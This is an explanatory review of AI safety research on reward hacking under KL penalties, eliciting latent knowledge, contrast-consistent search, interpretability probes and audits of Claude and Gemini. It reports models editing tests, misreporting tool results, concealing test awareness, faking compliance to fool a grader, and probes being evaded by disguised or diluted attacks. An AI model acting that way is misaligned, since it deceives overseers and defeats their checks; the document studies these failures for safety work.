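*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a limit on KL divergence can give almost no protection when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that they become rare slowly as their size increases. Suppose that outputs whose reward is too high by 10,000 have a probability of one in 100 million under the reference model. A policy that writes them 1% of the time gains 100 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.13 nats. All of that gain comes from the errors, because the other 99% of its outputs are no better than before. If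 errors of that size had a probability of $e^{-10000}$, as in a light-tailed distribution, the same shift would require a KL divergence of about 100 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ could raise the probability of these outputs only to one in 10 million.

Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails. They warned that future sources of reward might be different, since heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world. A reward based on money or on the number of people who click a link could plausibly be heavy-tailed. Light tails are only partly reassuring, because the gold score fell in the earlier experiments, which used ordinary learned reward models.

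A limit on drift is also only as good as the model it measures drift from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) examines reference models that imitate a trusted person. An imitator learns from a limited number of examples, so it can't rule out everything the person would refuse to do. Suppose it gives a probability of one in 1,000 to an action the person would never take. A policy that always takes this action has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person. A quantilizer has a similar weakness, because it too can only multiply the probabilities it starts with.

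Cohen and colleagues proposed a pessimistic imitator that assigns actions less probability when it is unsure and asks for help. They summarised the principle as "Don't do anything I might never do". But in an extreme case this rules out every action, and the agent has to rely on a person.

### Reasoning models without the penalty

The KL penalty became less common in 2025, when many developers trained models to reason about problems with checkable answers. The training objective in *DAPO* (2025), an openly published recipe, has no KL term, and *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long outputs, followed it in removing the term. Other methods kept the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce a leading reasoning model, describes one in REINFORCE++ and another in the Kimi team's recipe.

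When answers can be checked, the policy no longer trains against a learned reward model with exploitable flaws, which removes one reason for the penalty. The penalty also limits learning. If a correct solution earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct solution by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time would improve only to 2.7%. The formula would have treated the exploit in the worked example the same way if it had been a brilliant proof that the reference model rarely finds.

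DAPO does keep a different restraint called clipping, which limits how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that the KL penalty compares the policy with the fixed starting model to reduce reward hacking, while clipping compares it with its own recent version to keep training stable. Small updates can still add up to a large change. Even if no update raised a token's probability by more than 20%, a hundred updates could take it from one in 80 million to near certainty.

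The penalty was still standard in 2026 for training on human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an August 2026 textbook, says that RLHF typically includes it because the policy may exploit errors in the reward model. But *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as stabilizing training and preventing overfitting, with no mention of safety. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of Nathan Lambert's online course, reports that practice has moved from the adjustable weight of 2019 to a small fixed one, or to none in many reasoning recipes. It cites one open codebase that uses a weight of 0.05. With rewards between 0 and 1, that weight would in principle let the odds of an exploit rise by a factor of 485 million. These sources don't establish what OpenAI or Anthropic do in their own training.

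Research on forgetting has given labs a new performance reason to keep a model close to its base model. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicts how much of its old ability a model loses. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on example answers because it tended to find solutions closer to the base model. When the researchers built a set of example answers that minimized the divergence, training on those caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

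*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. The link also doesn't make a strong case for restoring the penalty, since reinforcement learning already stays fairly close to the starting model without one.

### A safeguard that lasts while it helps

Developers adopted the KL penalty because text became incoherent without it, and they dropped it where they could get better results that way. A lab that valued the penalty mainly as a limit on unforeseen behaviour would have had a reason to keep it whether or not it improved results.

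Developers can argue that the safety reason for the penalty had also lapsed, since a program that checks answers is harder to fool than a reward model. This is true for arithmetic problems with one correct answer, but less convincing for coding agents, which can edit the tests that check their work, as Anthropic found when it reviewed the training of Opus 5. A KL penalty might not have prevented that either. If the reference model tampered with tests even occasionally, a small penalty would still allow tampering to become frequent during training.

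The disagreement is about whether rewards will become good enough to trust. In the online discussion of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum version of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, one participant suggested finding a more accurate measure of what people care about and optimising that. Another doubted that people would ever give good feedback on tasks as complex as telling the truth, and saw staying close to existing data as important protection against bad feedback. If the second participant is right, the penalty matters most on tasks that nobody can check, which are also the tasks where labs will find it hardest to notice that they still need it.

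According to Lambert, restraints on drift are coming back now that models train with tools on a large scale. The new restraints measure drift from the distribution that generated the training outputs, rather than from a fixed reference model. That distribution moves with the policy, so they can keep training stable without limiting how far the model ends up from where it started.

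## Why has research on eliciting latent knowledge produced no standard training method?

The KL penalty may matter most on tasks that nobody can check. Research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) aims instead to make those tasks checkable, by getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot verify the answer. A working method would be valuable to a lab, which could use the answers to train models on problems beyond its own experts' abilities. But none of the labs' published training descriptions discussed above includes such a method.

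### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a fictional building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The Alignment Research Center published the report, and Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, was working there by then.

An AI system runs the vault's locks and machinery. Its core is a model called a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera would show during a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate those judgements, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a picture of a safe diamond. The predicted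 video would still look good, so the system could choose that sequence.

To predict the video correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its calculations, and this information is the latent knowledge. Christiano and his co-authors used "knowing" to mean roughly that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and helps the model predict accurately, though they had no formal definition. They wanted to add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer plain questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

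More cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool all of them. People may also be unable to interpret the data they already have. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that sends its laser scans to a human operator. The operator and the drone's AI receive the same measurements, but only the AI can tell from them how large an object is and how far away it is.

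### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it about situations people fully understand, reward correct answers, and hope it stays honest in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues described two very different reporters that this training could produce.

The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

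| Situation | Label from people | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes it | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief leaves a fake that nobody could detect | No reliable label | Gone | In the room |

Neither reporter makes any errors in the first three situations, so both get the same training score, and adding more examples like these would not change that. Their scores would differ only in the last situation, which people can't label reliably.

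Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and are fooled by a fake in ten of them. The direct translator's correct answers differ from those ten labels, so it scores 99%. A good enough human simulator repeats the mistakes and scores 100%, so training favours the wrong reporter.

Friedl and colleagues turned this argument into theorems. They described the training environment as a graph that records which quantities influence which others and what each party can observe. If $Y$ is the fact in question and $o$ is everything the agent observes, the answer $y$ is honest when

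$$\Pr_A(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ \Pr_A(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every alternative }\hat y,$$

where $\Pr_A$ stands for the agent's own beliefs. An honest answer can therefore be wrong. The evaluator, however, can reward only answers that match its own best guess about $Y$.

If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will imitate the evaluator instead of being honest. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, training may still produce an imitator if the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training. This second theorem applies to any training method that doesn't favor one agent over another when both perform equally well.

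That condition matters in practice because real training finds some solutions more easily than others, and the theorem gives no probability that it will find the dishonest one. Friedl and colleagues showed that an honest agent can't be guaranteed, a much weaker result than showing that one is unlikely. They also made the problem easier by assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

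### How the worst case defeated each proposal

Christiano and his co-authors looked for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposed a training method, and a "breaker" tried to describe a possible world, however unlikely, in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. The researchers chose this standard because they feared that a method that worked for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, before anyone could replace it. A solution also had to require only a little more computing than training the original model.

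The builder's first idea was to get better labels by having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the video. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that people could discover. The operator knows which one she used, but an observer might not think of it, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would make mistakes. A reporter that checks for all hundred flaws would get every label right but would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

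AI assistants could teach people more physics. One objection is that training a predictor might uncover facts with less computing than the assistants would need to explain them. With a limited computing budget, the predictor could then keep using facts that people don't yet understand.

The builder also tried to make dishonest reporters harder to learn by penalising complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a translator needs only something like a dictionary, so the penalty might favour the translator. This approach fails if the predictor represents the world very differently from the way we do. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, the translator might need an enormous dictionary to say how many people are in a room, and a model of human reasoning could be simpler.

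Another proposal penalised the reporter for using the predictor's later calculations. This should favour honesty, because the predictor calculates that a thief has taken the diamond before it calculates what the camera will show. The breaker imagined a careful thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, the predictor can calculate that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it, so a dishonest reporter could answer earlier than an honest one.

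The proposal to check for consistency came closer to working. People might compare two nearly identical scenes, with visible tampering in only one, and become suspicious if the reporter mentioned tampering only there. A dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across many scenes, which might take more computation than telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues thought there was probably a way to cheat that took little computation, but they called their argument for this "very far from watertight".

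### The contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited other people to play the builder by proposing training strategies. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a strategy that handled every known counterexample. A proposal could win without solving the problem if it forced the judges to think of a new counterexample.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. The organisers awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won the maximum prize of $50,000, and the organisers published counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

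The most popular prize-winning idea was to reward a reporter when its answers helped a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers should be more informative than a person's mistaken beliefs. But a reporter could pass information to the second AI in code, by choosing its wording or by making up answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Some entrants proposed restrictions to prevent this. The judges could still imagine cases where the restrictions would fail, but only by making more pessimistic assumptions.

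Sam Marks proposed that small changes in the world should lead to small changes in the answers. For example, a thief might put a fake picture in front of the camera a little faster in each of a series of thefts. A human simulator reports the theft until the picture goes up between two frames, when its answer switches abruptly to "the diamond is safe." The translator's answer doesn't jump. However, the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that reverses its meaning. Honest answers would then jump too.

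These counterexamples explain why the organisers accepted no solution, but they do not explain why labs ignored the proposals. A lab does not need a method that works in every possible world, and would probably accept one that usually improved its models, as labs did with RLHF. The organisers asked for a strategy that held up against objections on paper, without a trained model or a measured improvement, so the contest gave engineers little they could use directly.

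The Alignment Research Center's work later became more theoretical. On its blog, the centre describes a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence as addressing a problem "currently central" to its approach to ELK. Presuming independence means treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. This presumption underlies heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate when no proof is available. The 2021 report had expressed optimism that by the end of 2022 there would be significant progress towards a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible.

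### Contrast-consistent search

A more practical line of research began with Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They looked for a model's knowledge of the truth without using any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It has four steps:

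1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run the language model on both versions and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. Otherwise it would be easy to tell the two versions apart by their last word alone.
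4. Fit a probe, a small classifier that turns each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true.

Let $p^+$ be the probe's output for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ its output for the "No" version. For each question, the loss is

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence and prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

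| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe's final answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. As the last two rows show, the loss is the same if the probe gets every answer backwards. Burns and colleagues described a way to decide without labels whether to flip the answers, but in their experiments they reported whichever direction gave the higher accuracy.

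"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets. The averages exclude one model that had already trained on most of the datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that each of the two options came up equally often. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the adjusted answers and the probe. Results varied widely by model. Compared with the adjusted answers, CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% with T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% with RoBERTa.

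The result most relevant to ELK came from misleading prompts. The researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to the same model stayed above 80%. Most of the other models weren't misled, so this evidence that CCS can find the truth behind a false answer rests largely on UnifiedQA.

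The method also produces a separate detector and leaves the language model itself unchanged. To make the model more honest, a lab would still have to turn the detector's outputs into training data or rewards.

### What else satisfies the loss?

CCS relies on the assumption that few features other than truth have the same consistent structure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of a question has this structure, even whether the question has an even number of letters. If $h$ is 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, a probe with $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ has a consistency term of $[h-h]^2=0$. Its confidence term is also zero, because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero.

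The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, and a linear probe may be too simple to represent many of them. So Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In many runs, the CCS probe had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

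Real data rarely contains anything so artificial. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times. Still, a probe that predicts Alice's opinion closely resembles the human simulator of the 2021 report.

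Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether newer methods avoid these problems. Some of the team were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The tests covered methods that use no labels, such as CCS, and "easy-to-hard" methods, which are trained on simple labelled examples and then tested on harder ones. For example, one probe was trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested on judging solutions to maths problems.

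In one test, the models read statements from a fact-checking website, and the prompt asked whether each was factually correct. Most methods instead picked out each statement's political leaning. Other tests used unbalanced training data, because a company that wants to detect malicious code will mostly have examples of harmless code. In these training sets, 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe, whereas methods such as CCS assume a roughly even split. The last test mixed maths problems with political value judgements to see whether a method would be less confident about claims that have no correct answer.

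No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several detectors, or adding easy labelled examples to the unsupervised methods, helped only partly. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so they don't rule out better results with the strongest models of 2026.

Some of this research produces a usable training signal. Internal coherence maximization labels each statement in a dataset "true" or "false", looking for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. According to Canavan and colleagues, fine-tuning on such labels has matched fine-tuning on correct ones for small training sets. They tested a technique that reaches similar accuracy with less computation, but it and the other methods did significantly worse on their harder datasets. And where people can't check the answers, they can't tell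 whether the labels track the truth or something else that is equally consistent.

### Secrets that researchers planted

Elicitation has worked better on models that researchers built to hide something. Mallen and colleagues created such "quirky" models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes their main finding as being that linear probes could recover correct answers from the activations even when the models' outputs were wrong. This supports the premise of ELK that a model's internal state can contain a better answer than the one it gives.

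Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to play a game like Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt. The researchers recovered it both with methods that use only the model's outputs and with methods that examine its internal activity. Because the simpler, output-only methods also worked, the experiment doesn't show that finding this kind of secret requires looking inside a model.

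Other researchers train a system to report what a model knows. LatentQA and Activation Oracles are decoders, models that learn to interpret another model's activations. *Split Personality Training* instead trains an alternate persona within the same model, so that the reporter has direct access to the model's internal states.

Elicitation is easier when researchers plant the secret themselves, because they know the right answer and can score every guess, see which method works and improve it. The Taboo secret is also an ordinary word, so nobody has to translate an unfamiliar idea into human terms. But in the SmartVault, nobody knows whether the diamond is real, and the predictor may represent the theft in a way that matches no human concept. Success with planted secrets is encouraging, but a method tuned on them could still behave like a human simulator when the truth is unknown.

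### Missing signal or missing demand?

One explanation is that no trustworthy training signal exists where human labels are unavailable. Another is that ordinary training has made models honest enough for commercial use, so labs have had little reason to look for other methods.

Ordinary training has helped make models more honest. InstructGPT, for example, made up less information than GPT-3. But *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, notes that in some studies RLHF reduced honesty unless developers took steps to prevent it. Developers can take such steps when someone can check the answers, as is the case for many commercial uses. For example, a programmer can run the code a model writes, and a customer who asks for a summary can read the original.

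Models still fail to pass on what they know. Claude Opus 5, for example, left doubts out of its answers. Anthropic could find those doubts by reading the model's private reasoning, which is much easier than finding knowledge that the model never puts into words. A lab can work on the readable cases first, and may see little commercial benefit in solving the others.

But weak demand can't be the whole explanation, because researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic tested elicitation methods and found them unreliable. If the methods had worked, labs would have had good reason to use them, since more accurate answers to hard questions would improve both their products and safety. The missing signal therefore better explains why no method has become standard. Labs could keep releasing models without one probably because the models were honest enough on everyday tasks.

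More human labels would not separate a direct translator from a human simulator, because the two reporters give the same answers wherever people can label reliably. In its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center said it suspected that a solution would have to "open up the black box" and train on the model's structure as well as its answers. That would require tools that can read a model's internal state well enough to tell the two reporters apart.

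## How do labs use interpretability now?

Labs use interpretability tools to understand how a model produces a particular behaviour. Anthropic also uses them to audit models before release, and Google uses them to monitor what people ask Gemini to do. No existing tool is reliable enough to establish whether a model reports everything it knows.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer produces one activation, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers can treat these numbers as coordinates in a space, where many concepts seem to correspond to a direction. They call such a direction a feature.

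A linear probe is the simplest version of the classifiers used in the ELK experiments. It gives each activation $x$ a score $w^\top x$, and researchers usually fit the weights $w$ to labelled examples of one concept.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list that it has learned:

$$x\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction and $f_i\ge 0$ is its strength, which is zero for most directions. Training a basic version minimizes

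$$\Big\|x-\sum_i f_i\,d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term measures how much of the activation the sum fails to reproduce, and the second keeps the number of active directions small. Researchers then name each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. An SAE can therefore bring up a concept that nobody thought to look for.

### How sparse autoencoders lost to simpler probes

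In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped with the practical task of recognising prompts from users who want to do harm. They used Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The test prompts came from different datasets than the training prompts and included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Some prompts looked harmful but only asked the model to do something innocent with a dangerous text, such as repeat it in capitals.

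Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's approximation of each activation also did worse than one trained on the activation itself, which suggests that the SAE had lost information about harmful intent.

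The team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool. This experiment alone would not have persuaded the team, but other groups had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting poor-quality datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early gains from SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

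Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the harmful-intent test revealed little about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect breakdown of activations into human concepts might not produce a better classifier. A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

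Marks is right that a classification contest can't show whether the features are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later tested this more directly, using artificial data whose true features were known, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. But the contest was still the relevant test for a lab that needs a monitor.

SAEs did help the DeepMind team understand its training data. The team used them to find that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a probe could have learned the formatting instead of the intent. The team thought it could probably have found this without SAEs, given more time.

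### Gemini's production probes

Smith and colleagues expected linear probes to be useful for monitoring that takes little compute. Several of them then worked on *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes how to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks.

The probe reads the activations from one layer near the middle of the model, at every token of the user's prompt but not of the model's answer. Gemini has to compute these activations anyway, so the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge the prompt.

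A basic linear probe averages its scores over all $n$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j.$$

Averaging the token scores works on short prompts but fails on long ones. Suppose an attack consists of 20 tokens that score 5 each, and every harmless token scores −1. If the prompt also contains 20 harmless tokens, the average score is 2. If it contains 900,000, the average is −0.9999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack.

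Kramár and colleagues tested this by inserting attacks into code-filled prompts nearly a million tokens long. A linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%. Training on long prompts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much, because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory.

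The solution that needed less compute was to use the highest score instead of the average, so that harmless text can't dilute an attack. But a plain maximum produces many false alarms on long prompts, because each extra token is another chance for an error. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores too high, a prompt of 100 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens almost always does. The team therefore selected a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. This reduces the effect of a single odd token, while a short attack still scores high.

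| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe with a plain maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
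| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The last column also covers short prompts and conversations. It weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all users are harmless and the team wanted to flag very few of them.

The team also combined a probe with a language model in a cascade. The cascade passes prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the language model to judge. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Anthropic researchers had earlier tested a similar arrangement for Constitutional Classifiers, the company's filters against misuse.

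A monitor that can be scored with a single number is also easy to improve automatically. The team used AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and closed about half the gap between the attention probe and the best performance the team thought possible. The designs the team selected from this search also used something like a maximum.

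These findings informed the misuse probes that Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. But they did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defences. When another model rewrote attacks to disguise them, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

### Turning activations into text

A probe scores a concept chosen in advance, and SAE features need a trained researcher to interpret them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that produces a written explanation instead. It uses two more copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, takes an activation and writes a description of it. The second, the activation reconstructor, receives only the description and predicts the original numbers from it. The two copies are trained together to make the reconstructed activation closer to the original.

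*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) calls the method unsupervised because nobody has to supply correct descriptions. Anthropic called its tool an "activation oracle" in the Opus 4.6 system card but later renamed it to avoid confusion with the original activation oracles, which learn from supervised examples.

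The design resembles the ELK contest idea of rewarding a reporter for helping a second AI, and it has a similar weakness. The score rewards descriptions that convey information to the second copy, but those descriptions may not give a human reader an accurate understanding.

Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions can be wrong. In one case, the tool described a text as containing a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't there. That kind of error can be caught by checking the text, but errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

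Anthropic also tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor with the tool, but without the training data, identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability methods.

### What audits found inside Claude

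Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the results of its tools, and an audit finding helped explain this apparent dishonesty. In one test, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model meant to mislead.

They then built an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the output. It showed that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this answer overrode the tool's result. The false report therefore didn't begin as an attempt to deceive. But the deception features became active just after the model wrote 491, which suggests that the model then registered the report as false. They could not have distinguished these two stages from the answer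 alone.

Looking inside models also revealed that they recognised tests without saying so. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In most of the turns with signs of awareness, the model never mentioned it. The rate of such turns was about 0.3% in a sample of real coding sessions inside the company.

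The 7.6% figure depends heavily on the activation verbalizer. A separate probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. But the low figure for real sessions shows that the verbalizer wasn't finding test awareness everywhere.

To see whether test awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed the directions associated with it in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. The ordinary audit had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was. Even with the directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did without suppression.

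In one of the more troubling cases from training, Mythos Preview used a method its instructions had forbidden and left a false sign of compliance in its code. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to fooling one. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning caused the behaviour.

### Did the findings affect a release?

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both Google DeepMind studies, thought in February 2026 that labs' uses of interpretability in audits were experimental and had little influence. This matches the Opus 4.6 system card from the same month, in which Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" the methods and that none of the increases in misaligned behaviour it had seen affected its deployment assessment.

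By April, Anthropic was using the methods on a larger scale. While training Mythos Preview, it regularly checked samples of the model's work for SAE features linked to deception, reward hacking and other concerns. Claude then sorted the flagged cases, and people reviewed the worst. But when Anthropic decided not to release the model generally, it gave the model's cyber capabilities as the main reason and did not cite any of the interpretability findings.

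Nanda's view therefore still holds for release decisions, at least as far as Anthropic has explained them, but it fits training less well. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the text descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. In the Mythos Preview checks, a feature related to guilt became active when the model emptied files it had been asked to delete. The training task had a bug, and the model had no tool for deleting files. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that these checks revealed, though it never used the features directly as a training signal.

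### Which uses have labs adopted?

Google uses probes to monitor Gemini for misuse. The probes don't improve Gemini's answers, and in tests the selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. It is cheap to run, but a lab with no interest in preventing misuse would have little reason to use it.

Marks would not count these probes as interpretability. In his view, using a probe only as a classifier, without studying the direction it has found, is ordinary machine learning. By that standard, Google adopted the probes for a job that didn't require anyone to understand the model.

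Labs use some interpretability methods only in research or audits. Anthropic's audits fall into this group because people decide what to do about each finding. Work on understanding models does too. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority but did not drop them.

Of the ways labs use interpretability, finding faults in training data is the closest to being absorbed into capability work. Even a lab that cared only about its product would want to find out why its model answered English prompts in Russian. But Anthropic first ran its feature checks at this scale on Mythos Preview, and the text descriptions are still too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

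## What happens when a model is trained on signals from its own internals?

Anthropic checked Claude Mythos Preview's internal features during training but did not use them to reward the model. Other researchers have rewarded small open models using probes of their internals. Some of these models became more accurate or more honest, while others learned to score well on the probe without doing the task.

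A probe can use little compute to score qualities that no program can check, such as whether a claim in a long answer is true. But a lab might also want to use the probe to test whether the finished model is deceptive, and training the model on the probe's scores could make the probe useless for that test.

### Probes as a reward for fixing mistakes

A long factual answer may contain dozens of claims, and checking each one with a web search is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to replace most of that checking when they trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to correct its own mistakes. They all work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Their method works as follows:

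1. Gemma writes a long answer to a question about a subject such as law or biology.
2. One probe marks each stretch of text that makes a checkable claim. Another estimates the probability that the claim is false.
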